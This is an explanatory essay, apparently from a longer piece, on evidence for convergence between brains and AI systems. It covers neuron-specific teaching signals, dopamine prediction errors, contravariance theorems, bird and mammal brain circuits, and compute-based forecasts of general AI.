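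Other researchers think the benefit comes from the differences. Yuhang Song and colleagues argue that a network learns better from one example at a time, as animals must, if its activity settles before its connections change. Zahid and colleagues find this intriguing but note that the advantage may not hold against backpropagation with the improved optimisers engineers normally use. If Song's team is right, brains and AI systems would have good reasons to learn differently, since a company can train its models on huge batches of examples and an animal can't learn that way.

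Salvatori and Forasassi achieved depth in a different way, by joining the ends of a shallow network into a loop. Activity can circulate for as long as a problem requires, while errors pass through at most four hidden layers. Their networks solved 99.3% of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles. They also trained a small looped transformer on text, including simple children's stories, and it matched a network of the same size trained by a conventional method. The cortex is also full of loops, and the researchers added theirs to solve a training problem, which is a small point in favour of convergence. The point is weaker because the learning algorithm itself came from neuroscience. Developers still train the leading language models with backpropagation.

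### Teaching signals for individual neurons

To test whether neurons receive individual corrections, an experimenter has to know which way each neuron should change. In ordinary learning, such as practising the piano, many neurons change their activity, but no one can tell which changes improve the playing.

Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues solved this problem by choosing how particular neurons would affect a task. In a study published in *Nature* in February 2026, they connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a visual display. Activity in some of these neurons moved the display towards a reward, and activity in the others moved it away. According to MIT, the mice learned within a week to activate the first group and keep the second quiet, which earned them more of a sugary reward.

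The researchers recorded activity in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. They also recorded the cell bodies, because a neuron's own firing can spread back into its dendrites and look like an incoming signal. During learning, the dendrites of the two groups received opposite signals, in line with the groups' opposite roles. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn the task.

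A single signal broadcast to the whole brain would not produce this pattern, because it would reach both groups alike. Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals. Blocking activity in dendrites could also disrupt learning in less specific ways, so the opposite signals are the stronger evidence. We would be perhaps five times as likely to see them if the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals as if it relies on broadcasts alone.

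The experiment doesn't show whether brains use backpropagation. The ten or so neurons controlled the display directly, like the output neurons of an artificial network. An output neuron's correction depends only on its own effect on the result, and even very simple algorithms can calculate it. Backpropagation differs from simpler algorithms in how it corrects hidden neurons. Their corrections depend on the weights downstream, as the correction for w₁ does in the chain. To test for this, researchers could record neurons that affect the display only through other neurons, reverse the roles of those other neurons, and check whether the signals at the recorded neurons' dendrites also reverse.

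It is also unclear how the brain obtained the signals. A computer applied the rule connecting neurons to the display, so the brain had no chain of synapses through which to trace the error back. It may have learned each neuron's role by trial and error. Predictive coding and several other theories also predict neuron-specific signals, so the result hardly favours backpropagation over them.

A dendritic signal that follows an error doesn't necessarily drive learning. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick one of two spouts depending on a sound, then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left spout stood partly where the mice used to aim for the right one. On trials that cued the right spout, the typical rate of misdirected licks rose from 6% to 42%. The mice corrected some of these errors immediately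 but not others, so the researchers could separate activity related to the error from activity related to correcting it. They found distinctive dendritic activity selectively associated with the corrections. This activity may help guide the next movement, change synapses, or both. The researchers didn't block it, so they can't tell which of these it does.

### Dopamine and temporal difference learning

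Dopamine is the standard example of a broadcast signal, because it reaches large groups of neurons without regard to what each contributed. The reward prediction error that it seems to carry is a single number. In temporal difference learning, if V(now) is the reward the learner currently expects, V(next) is what it expects a moment later and r is any reward it receives in between, the error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

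where γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then changes V(now) by αδ, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. On the first trial the light has no value yet, so there is no error when it appears and an error of 1 when the juice arrives. The light's value then rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5 when the light appears, and another 0.5 when the juice arrives because the juice is only 0.5 better than expected. On the third trial the errors are 0.75 and 0.25. Eventually the error is 1 at the light and 0 at the juice. If the juice then fails to appear, the error is −1.

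Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys showed this sequence in dopamine cells, which at first fired in response to unexpected juice, later responded to the cue instead, and paused when expected juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out the match with the algorithm in *Science*. A less obvious prediction of the algorithm is that the error should move back gradually through the moments between cue and reward as the animal learns. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported such a shift in mice in 2022.

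The match between dopamine signals and temporal difference errors is better evidence of convergence than anything so far from backpropagation, since nobody based the algorithm on recordings of dopamine cells. A likelihood ratio of 3 might be fair for the claim that systems that learn from delayed rewards tend to use prediction errors. But the match is weak evidence about how either system uses the error. In the DeepMind network that learned to play Atari games, the temporal difference error was a single number at the output, and backpropagation turned it into separate corrections for all the weights. Brains may combine dopamine with neuron-specific signals like those in Francioni's mice, but no one has shown how.

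The match between dopamine and reward prediction errors has also become less clear. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times without any cue. On a simple reading of the theory, the dopamine response to these rewards should start high and then stay level or fall, but it grew with repetition. Jeong's team proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what might have caused it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In 2023 Luke Coddington and colleagues argued that dopamine sets the speed of learning instead of supplying the error signal. The finding by Costa and colleagues that dopamine tracks prediction errors about cues with no reward value is a milder challenge, because dopamine would still signal prediction errors, though not only about reward.

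Defenders of the theory have responded with their own experiments. In 2025 Lechen Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original cue fell when these rewards came without warning, but not when another cue announced them. A temporal difference model could explain both results and Jeong's model could not, but the temporal difference model needed a suitable description of the waiting time between trials. The theory doesn't specify how an animal divides its experience into states, and a modeller who can choose the states can fit a wide range of results. The basic idea of a reward prediction error has survived these challenges so far, but the exact algorithm is less certain than the textbook account suggests.

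### Predicting a range of rewards

Distributional reinforcement learning started in AI. Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced a version of it at DeepMind in 2017, and it improved performance on Atari games. An ordinary learner that gets a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability learns to predict the average, 5, even though it never gets that reward. A distributional learner represents both possible rewards.

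One way to do this is to use many predictors that react differently to good and bad news. Each predictor has a learning rate α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones. With rewards of 0 and 10, a predictor stops changing on average when α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, or

V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻).

A balanced predictor settles at 5. One that learns three times as fast when a reward is higher than predicted as when it is lower settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces a positive error in the predictors at 5 and 2.5 and a negative error in the one at 7.5.

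If dopamine cells work like this, they should switch from a negative response, which signals a disappointing reward, to a positive one at different reward sizes. The standard theory implies that they should all switch at about the same size. In a 2020 *Nature* paper, Dabney and colleagues tested this using existing recordings from mice given rewards of seven different sizes at random. The cells switched at different sizes, and those that switched at larger rewards also responded more strongly to positive errors relative to negative ones, as the algorithm requires. Dabney and colleagues could also roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received from the cells' responses.

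This case avoids two common weaknesses of convergence claims. Engineers had adopted the method because it worked, and the theory couldn't have influenced recordings that other scientists had already made. But the theory did influence the choice of analysis, and the data came from only a few dozen cells.

Dopamine cells might also differ because each receives information about different features of the situation, such as the animal's position or speed, and calculates an error from that information alone. In 2024 Rachel Lee and colleagues showed that this could produce the variety without the cells representing a range of rewards. Their account explains many of the differences between cells, but the specific link between a cell's switching point and its balance of positive and negative responses fits the distributional account more naturally.

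More recent evidence comes from the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives much of the dopamine. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues recorded striatal activity in mice while varying the average and the spread of rewards independently. The activity reflected both. One major class of cells mainly represented the better outcomes, and another the worse ones. Removing the dopamine input disorganised the information about spread but left the information about the average intact. Lee's account of dopamine cells doesn't predict this, so the case for distributional learning in the brain is stronger than it was in 2020, although the evidence still comes from mice in simple reward tasks.

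## Is there a theoretical reason to expect convergence?

Past resemblances between AI systems and brains support a forecast of more only if their cause will continue to operate. The best candidate for that cause is the contravariance principle, the claim that the harder a task is, the fewer and more alike its solutions are. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of it for artificial networks. The theorems apply to similarly built networks that solve the same task without redundant units, and a brain and a chatbot probably don't come close to meeting those conditions. Theory gives some reason to expect AI systems and brains to keep representing similar features, but much less reason to expect similar architectures.

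### Why hard tasks might have similar solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021; journal version 2024) proposed the principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* to explain why networks trained only to label photographs can predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories. If only a few designs work, then evolution and engineers have probably arrived at similar ones.

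Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B, so A can't have more solutions than B, which they admit is a tautology. But convergence also requires the remaining solutions to be more alike, and that doesn't follow. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lay along a line, at every whole number from 0 to 10. Two different solutions picked at random would be 4 apart on average. If a harder task ruled out all of them except 0 and 10, the two remaining solutions would be 10 apart.

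Whether hard tasks leave similar solutions is therefore an empirical question. Cao and Yamins describe four possibilities:

- **Unique**: evolution could have reached a solution by only one route.
- **Convergent**: several distant lineages reached solutions, and all of them are similar.
- **Contingent**: very different solutions were possible, but only one happened to evolve.
- **Multiple**: very different solutions evolved.

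Models that solve the task should resemble the brain only in the unique and convergent cases. Biology alone often can't separate a unique solution from a contingent one, because nature contains only one kind of solution in both cases. A network trained from scratch is a second attempt at the problem, so a match with the brain is informative.

A match between a network and a brain is more informative if it could not easily have arisen in other ways. Cao and Yamins compare it to the discovery of the structure of DNA, where the pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph would have been very unlikely if the proposed structure were wrong. They point out that untrained networks, shallower networks and the wrong layers of trained networks all predicted the monkeys' neurons less well. This is good evidence that the match isn't trivial, but the comparison with DNA now looks too strong, since chance inflates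 some similarity scores and an untrained DINOv3 already reaches a third of the trained network's brain score.

### When a linear map implies matching units

Yamins and Nayebi distinguish two kinds of similarity between networks, weak and strong alignment (unrelated to AI alignment). Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns one layer's activity into the other's. Brain scores measure this kind of similarity. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from differences in scale.

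Weak alignment seems much easier to achieve. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, any invertible matrix could scramble the hidden units without changing the output. But in a network that turns negative sums into zero, scrambling the units usually changes the output. Suppose network A has two units with sums a and b, and network B has two units with sums a + b and a − b. A linear map converts one pair of sums exactly into the other. The table shows what happens to two inputs.

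| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| A's sums | (−1, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| B's sums | (2, −4) | (1, −5) |
| A's activity after negatives become zero | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| B's activity after negatives become zero | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

A's activity is now the same for both inputs but B's differs, so no map of any kind could turn A's activity into B's. If B's next layer uses its first unit, the two networks won't be even weakly aligned at that next layer. Conversely, if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units in the earlier layer must already match.

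The argument covers only units that the network uses. A unit of this type is used if some inputs push its sum above zero and others push it below, and if the next layer gives its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units in a layer with which any network of the given design can solve the task to the required accuracy. If the layer has d units and the two networks are exactly weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then

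share of units that match ≥ m/d.

For example, if a task requires a layer of 1,000 units to use at least 800 of them, at least 80% of the units must match. If the layer had 10,000 units and the task still required only 800, only 8% would be guaranteed to match.

Real networks are almost never exactly weakly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi prove a version that allows for mismatch at the two layers by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch. The penalty also depends on constants they have not calculated for any standard architecture, so nobody can yet say how many matching units a given brain score guarantees. DINOv3's average brain score of 0.09 is far from an exact linear map, although noise in the scans explains part of the shortfall.

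### Working back from the output

Nayebi previously proved that two minimal systems that perform almost perfectly on the same tasks must be related by some reversible map, but that map could be extremely complicated. The new paper's zippering theorem shows when the map is linear. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, then, with rare exceptions, they are strongly aligned at every earlier layer too. The theorem doesn't explain why two networks would be weakly aligned.

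The proof works backwards from the outputs, which are the same for both networks. If the networks' units differed one layer earlier, the nonlinear step would turn that difference into different outputs, so the units must match there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer. The name comes from an earlier observation by Imran Thobani and colleagues, who compared networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights. The networks were close to linearly related just before each nonlinear step, less so after it, and close to linearly related again at the next layer, a pattern like the teeth of a zip.

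A layer is minimal, roughly, if each unit does something the others don't. Layers fail to be minimal only when particular combinations of weights cancel out, and weights chosen at random have zero probability of producing such a network. Training does not choose weights at random, though. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour these networks, but they leave the question open.

Small differences at the output can also grow on the way back. If a mismatch at one layer can be up to L times as large at the layer before, then k layers back from the output

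share of units that match ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d),

where e is the mismatch at the output and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match. Take a layer of 1,000 units, with e = 0.1, θ = 0.9 and L = 2. The theorem guarantees that 99.6% of units match one layer back and 74% match four layers back. Five layers back, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The layers may still be alike, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to think so. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

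### Do brains and AI models meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergent evolution between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable", provided that both are minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They argue that large AI models may have less spare capacity than their number of weights suggests, because the relevant measure is the width of a layer, which is far smaller. One common vision transformer represents each patch of an image with only 768 numbers, which is few given how much a photograph might contain. Language models also keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra units are useful. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal networks in brains because they save energy.

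This is a good answer to the objection about used units, but the zippering theorem also requires units that don't share work, and there are reasons to expect sharing in both artificial networks and brains. Training with dropout encourages a network to spread information so that it can do without any one unit. Brains lose neurons, so they also need some redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi can count exact duplicates as one unit, so duplicates do little harm to the argument, but partial overlap is harder to deal with. They suggest measuring how much capacity networks need by narrowing layers and retraining, or by removing units until performance drops.

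A more serious problem is that the theorems require both networks to solve the same task. A vision model that names objects does part of what a monkey's visual system does, but human brains did not evolve to predict the next word of a web page. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their theory from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which concerns networks that learn different tasks in the same world. They expect less similarity in that case, and support for the hypothesis is still mostly empirical. Comparisons between language models and brains fall under this hypothesis. The theorems therefore justify raising the prior odds of convergence in vision, where the tasks overlap, but give little reason to raise them for language or reasoning.

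The evidence from artificial networks is mixed. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Ann Huang and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks trained on harder tasks computed in more similar ways, even though their weights became more different. That is what contravariance predicts. But most of the dimensions that Chen and Bonner measured differed even between copies of one network trained on the same photographs. The task of navigating also allowed many solutions, and grid cells appeared only when researchers added further requirements.

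The theorems extend to networks of different depths and widths, as long as their layers can be paired up. They extend only partly to transformers, where feed-forward units and attention heads should match, but the individual numbers in the vectors that the layers update and pass on need not. The proofs don't cover networks of spiking neurons with loops, like those in the brain.

Yamins and Nayebi also argue that the choice of similarity measure is "a bit moot", because on hard tasks a match on the loosest measure implies a match on the strictest. If so, models that tie on one measure should rarely differ on another. But the vision models that Höfling et al. tested did differ in this way, and the top scorers on the ordinary measure had been trained on tasks as different as predicting video and matching pictures with captions. Either these models are not close enough to the ideal for the theorem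 to apply, or their tasks are not hard enough.

### Different limits on brains and machines

A task is only one of the constraints on a solution. Cao and Yamins note that evolution also had to work with particular proteins, a limited energy supply, slow components and a brain that has to grow from an embryo. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, point out that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's resting energy but makes up only about 2% of its mass. Limited energy favours sparse activity, with few neurons firing at once, and learning rules that need only local information. AI companies can build models with dense activity and many more weights than a task needs, and train them on far more words than a child could ever hear.

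These limits also reduce the number of workable solutions, but they rule out different solutions for brains than for AI systems. Suppose a task has 100 solutions, of which ten fit within a brain's resource limits and ten run fast on graphics chips. The two sets of ten may not overlap. We should therefore expect brains and AI systems to converge where the task determines the solution and to diverge where the solution depends on the hardware.

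Edge detectors in the primary visual cortex (V1) seem to result from the task, or at least from the nature of images. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network to transmit pictures with as little activity as possible, and it developed units much like those in V1. Networks trained to recognise objects, with no such limit on activity, develop them too. Cao and Yamins report that these networks predict V1 responses even better than Olshausen and Field's does. When different training objectives lead to the same feature, we can be more confident that future systems will have it.

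Dittrich and Kinne offer a different theory of why brains and networks converge. A learner can often rely on shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. When conditions change, the learner has to store exceptions, and these take up more space with each new setting. Suppose it takes 100 extra bits to represent the shape of a cow, while the grass shortcut needs ten bits of exceptions for every new kind of scene. Beyond ten kinds of scene, representing the shape takes fewer bits. On this theory, any efficient learner in a changing world, whether a brain or an artificial network, will end up with the features that stay reliable.

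The theory's forecasts differ from those of contravariance because it implies that resemblance depends on how varied a system's experience is as well as how hard its task is. Dittrich and Kinne accept that shared images, tasks and architectures might explain the existing matches without their theory. To test this, they propose keeping the data and architecture fixed, varying how much conditions change during training, and checking whether brain-model similarity rises by more than the model's accuracy can explain. Höfling et al. describe earlier work by Colin Conwell and colleagues in which the variety of a model's training images was the most consistent influence on its similarity to the brain. That result fits both the theory and contravariance, because more varied images also make the task harder. Dittrich and Kinne also make their theory harder to test by treating the differences between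 brains and AI as different trade-offs under the same principle, which leaves fewer observations that could count against it.

### One function, many mechanisms

The opposite view draws on multiple realisability, the idea in philosophy that many different physical mechanisms can perform the same function. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't simply be a state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a very different brain. If the same holds for intelligence, AI could match people at everything and still work differently from the brain.

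Multiple realisability means that a task can be done in different ways, and contravariance means that fewer ways remain as the task gets harder, so the two are compatible. A computer can put a million names in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours, which takes up to about 500 billion comparisons, or by merging short sorted lists into longer ones, which takes about 20 million. A tight deadline rules out swapping but leaves merging and several other fast methods, which work quite differently from one another. Cao and Yamins likewise don't claim that any task has only one solution.

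An essay in The Transmitter applies this view to AI. In 1945 John von Neumann set out the design of the modern digital computer in a report that cited only the 1943 paper on model neurons. Computer science and neuroscience soon diverged, and the essay predicts that AI and neuroscience will too. Ten years ago, recurrent networks, whose loops resemble the brain's, seemed the most promising approach to speech and language. But error signals tended to fade or explode as they passed back through a long sequence. Transformers solved that problem by removing the loops. Digital computers also allow many operations that would be awkward for neurons, so engineers have more designs to choose from than evolution had.

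This history is good evidence that AI can advance by moving away from the brain's architecture. It is less informative about representations, and any remaining resemblance is better evidence of convergence because engineers didn't copy it. The energy that transformers consume has led engineers to reconsider recurrent designs, which are more brain-like. But as The Transmitter notes, new designs such as Mamba don't necessarily have counterparts in the brain either.

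Mamba and other recurrent designs, such as RWKV and xLSTM, perform about as well as transformers of similar size. What these networks have in common may come from their training method, since they all learn by backpropagation to predict the next word of similar text, and brains don't share that method. Some people instead take the similar performance as a sign that the details of the architecture hardly matter, and that any reasonable network will learn much the same things from the same text. If they are right, the brain may have learned those things too.

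The parity between designs is evidence against convergence in architecture. If several designs work equally well, the task doesn't force engineers to use any one of them, let alone the brain's. A likelihood ratio of about 0.5 seems fair for the claim that capable systems must share an architecture. For the claim that they must share representations, the ratio is close to 1 until researchers look inside the rival designs, because equal scores don't show whether two networks reached them in the same way.

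### Birds, mammals and the same circuit twice

Bird and mammal brains may be an example of convergent evolution. Birds have no neocortex, yet ravens plan for the future and crows can count (*Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, Quanta Magazine, 2025). In both birds and mammals, sensory information passes through three kinds of excitatory neuron in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian neocortex. One kind receives signals from the thalamus, the next combines them, and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and biologists disagree about whether that ancestor already had this circuit.

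In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (*Science*, February 2025), Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues examined how the circuit forms in chicks, mice and geckos. They labelled cells at different stages of development to find when each kind of neuron forms, and measured which genes chick and mouse cells use. In one of the two chick circuits they studied, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, while in mice other neurons form before them. The neurons of this chick circuit also come from a different region of the embryo, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. A single stem cell in a mouse can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, but a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell.

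Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) reports that the finished circuits in birds and mammals seem to work alike, but embryos build them in radically different ways. Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares this to the wings of birds and bats. A second study, described in University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, catalogued the cell types of the bird brain. It found that birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates, but their excitatory neurons evolved in their own way.

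The case for convergence is strong but not conclusive. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't definitively rule out a common origin. The ancestor might have had the circuit, and its descendants might have since changed how they build it. Suzuki and Hirata (2014), in *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, argued that the ancestor already had several of the neuron types found in the neocortex and the genetic program that makes them. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes the wider debate over which parts of the pallium correspond across vertebrates as unresolved. Geckos also complicate the case. One of their circuits forms in the same order as the mammalian circuit and another in the same order as the chick circuit, so geckos and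 mice might have inherited the order they share.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also simulated the growth of both circuits and found similar activity even though the circuits were built in different sequences. This adds little evidence, because the simulation connected the neurons at random and didn't test what the circuits compute.

If the circuits did evolve separately, "functionality limits diversity", as Rueda-Alaña and colleagues put it. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems reasonable for the claim that demanding tasks push animal brains towards similar circuits. Even then, the limit applies to some features more than others. The mammalian neocortex is a stack of layers, while most of the bird pallium consists of clusters of cells, so the same chain of connections can fit into very different layouts.

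For AI the ratio should be lower, perhaps 1.2. Birds and mammals started with the same kinds of inhibitory neuron and a thalamus that already sent sensory information to the pallium. They also have similar limits on energy and speed, and they use their brains for many of the same tasks, such as finding food and avoiding predators. Contravariance would lead us to expect similar circuits under those conditions, but an AI system shares very few of them.

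## Does convergence bring forward forecasts of general AI?

Convergence with the brain was once a fair reason to expect general AI sooner, but it has become a weak one. In the 2010s nobody could test what very large networks would do, so forecasters looked to the brain for hints. Now they can look at the systems themselves, which in 2026 proved famous theorems and rewrote large programs. Similarity to the brain could still inform forecasts of abilities that AI systems haven't yet shown, such as learning on the job for months, and of the chance that progress suddenly speeds up.

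### If evolution also found backpropagation

In 2018 a writer on LessWrong asked whether human intelligence depends on a "secret sauce" that deep learning lacks, and suggested that finding out whether the brain learns by backpropagation could settle the question. If it does, then evolution and engineers found the same way to train large networks, and the remaining work toward general AI is mostly engineering. If the brain uses some other algorithm, and still learns from far fewer examples on about as much power as a laptop, researchers have probably missed something important.

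A negative answer is harder to interpret, because backpropagation may be like the wheel. No animal has wheels, but that doesn't show that legs are better. A wheel has to turn separately from its axle, and it is hard to see how evolution could produce that in small steps. The argument therefore has four cases.

| Could brains have evolved backpropagation? | Do they use it? | What follows for general AI |
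|---|---|---|
| No, living cells can't do it | No | Nothing clear |
| No, evolution had no route to it | No | Nothing clear |
| Yes | No | It is probably far off |
| Yes | Yes | It is probably near |

Neuroscientists still don't know which row is right. The teaching signals in Francioni's mice are evidence against a single broadcast signal, but they fit several theories besides backpropagation.

Some readers objected that the question was too narrow. If the brain gets the same derivatives as backpropagation by another method, engineers have missed nothing. A learning algorithm is also only part of a mind. Children seem to learn grammar from too few sentences to work it out from scratch, so they may start with a good deal built in. Even if we proved that they learn the rest by backpropagation, we still wouldn't know what is built in.

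Another reader looked at AI's own history instead of the brain and suggested that the field had needed no major theoretical insight since the 1980s. On this view, 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in about three years. This is more useful to a forecaster than knowing how brains learn, though it doesn't show that general AI is near. Developers have since taken backpropagation from labelling photographs to proving theorems without finding out whether brains use it. Confirming that they do would be a major discovery in neuroscience, but it would hardly change what we expect the algorithm to do in machines.

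### A lifetime of computing

Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* estimated how much computing power general AI would need. He reasoned that if the cortex and deep learning are both general-purpose learners, general AI could arrive around the time that artificial networks match the brain's number of neurons and synapses. One graphics chip could already train a network with about 10 billion connections. The brain has about 100 trillion, so by that count matching it would take about 10,000 chips. A critic replied in the comments that whenever a technique becomes fashionable in AI, someone claims that the brain works the same way.

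In 2022 Cannell switched to counting operations over a lifetime:

P = C × T,

where C is the number of operations in each step of learning, T is the number of steps, and P is the total training compute. He claims that the abilities of the best brains and networks rise with P, provided that they have enough capacity to store what they learn. A human brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each of which can signal up to 100 times a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which Cannell rounds to 10²⁵. The table shows some of his other estimates.

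| Brain or network | Operations | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | Live as a worm |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | Navigate and forage |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Label photographs |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Hunt and play |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Use tools and plan |
| VPT (2022) | 5 × 10²² | Make diamond tools in Minecraft |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Handle many language tasks |
| Human | 10²⁵ | Nearly everything people do |

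Cannell extrapolated the growth of training compute to forecast AI about as capable as ravens between 2016 and 2024 and as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. He gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by 2032.

Training runs have now reached the amount of compute in Cannell's forecast. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, or 50 human lifetimes by Cannell's count. GPT-4 plainly wasn't general AI, but this is consistent with his model, because he treated the brain's figure as uncertain by about a factor of ten and expected the chance of success to rise gradually as projects went past it. It is harder to judge whether AI's abilities match his forecast, and the period it covers has only just begun. The systems of late 2026 beat nearly all mathematicians on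 some problems, which fits the forecast, but they still don't learn a job over months as a new employee does.

Much of this success did not depend on comparing AI with brains. Machine learning researchers had already found that networks improve predictably with more computing power, and anyone who extended that trend in 2022 would have expected much better AI by 2026. The comparison with brains adds an estimate of the computation needed to reach human level, 10²⁵ operations, which is the least certain part of the forecast. That estimate assumes synapses signal at their maximum rate. Real synapses signal about once a second on average, which lowers the estimate to 2 × 10²³ operations, a level GPT-3 passed in 2020.

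Cannell's table also includes the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing. Compute matters only if the algorithm turns it into learning, so the forecast depends on the assumption that networks learn roughly as much per operation as brains do. Convergence is supposed to justify that assumption. Cannell's evidence for convergence included the 2021 study by Schrimpf's team, which split its data in a way that exaggerated the match between language models and brains. This flaw weakens the forecast only slightly, because the forecast rests mainly on the trend in compute.

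### Birds and aeroplanes

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that differences between brains and AI are almost no evidence about when AI will arrive. A sceptic in the late 1800s could have listed many things that birds did and machines didn't, such as flapping, soaring for miles without effort, steering without crashing and growing new feathers. People built working aeroplanes even though nobody understood how birds did some of these things.

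Kokotajlo suspected that one variable, the power of an engine relative to its weight, had set the date of powered flight. His assistant Amogh Nanjajjar collected figures for historical engines. The ratio improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time that engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not the decade. Bad designs such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine 100 times as strong. But more power makes a working design easier to find, because the design can be less efficient. He expects more computing power to help AI researchers in the same way.

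Kokotajlo argues that the brain would look complicated even if a simpler network ten times its size could do everything it does. A brain that large would need ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances to kill the child. Evolution would therefore have favored instincts and efficient circuits that engineers may be able to do without. Anyone who says that general AI is far off because current AI lacks some feature of the brain has to show that the feature is necessary and that engineers won't find it soon after they have enough computing power.

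The same reasoning weakens the argument that general AI is closer because neural networks resemble brains. If the timing of powered flight depended on engines, then discovering in 1900 that a good glider's wing was curved like a bird's would not have been a reason to expect powered flight sooner. Likewise, if the timing of general AI depends mostly on compute, finding edge detectors in an image network, like those in the visual cortex, is not a reason to expect general AI sooner.

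Kokotajlo's argument still requires AI to resemble the brain in some way. Bird muscle was a sensible yardstick for aeroplanes, which also generate lift with wings. It would have been no guide to the hot-air balloon, which carried people in 1783 without an engine. If AI is more like the balloon, the brain's computing power is no guide to when it will arrive. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like someone to check other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

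### What biological anchors got right and wrong

Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed forecast of this kind in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The blogger Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra estimated how much computing the brain does, then how much computing it would take to train a network of that size with current methods. She then allowed for better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Her central date for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did was around the 2050s.

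In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits the report with predicting that bigger networks would keep getting better and that an AI boom would follow. But he no longer finds a forecast in the 2050s plausible. He says most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, except those from people who expect the current approach to fail.

A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's explanation of where Cotra's forecast went wrong. She came close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. Algorithms alone would take 35 years to make training 10,000 times cheaper at 30% a year, but a little over eight at 200%, or tripling every year. Her figure came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.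 Alexander doubts some readers' suspicion that she also felt pressure to reach a respectable date, since no other study of algorithmic progress existed at the time.

The reader David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a separate weakness in the link to the brain, and Alexander passed it on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra assumed that AI algorithms were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they could hardly measure the state of AI in 2020. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

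Neither Cotra's most accurate estimates, of budgets and chip prices, nor her most damaging mistake had anything to do with the brain. Her report is therefore better evidence for tracking the inputs to AI than for comparing AI with biology.

### The brain as the missing ingredient

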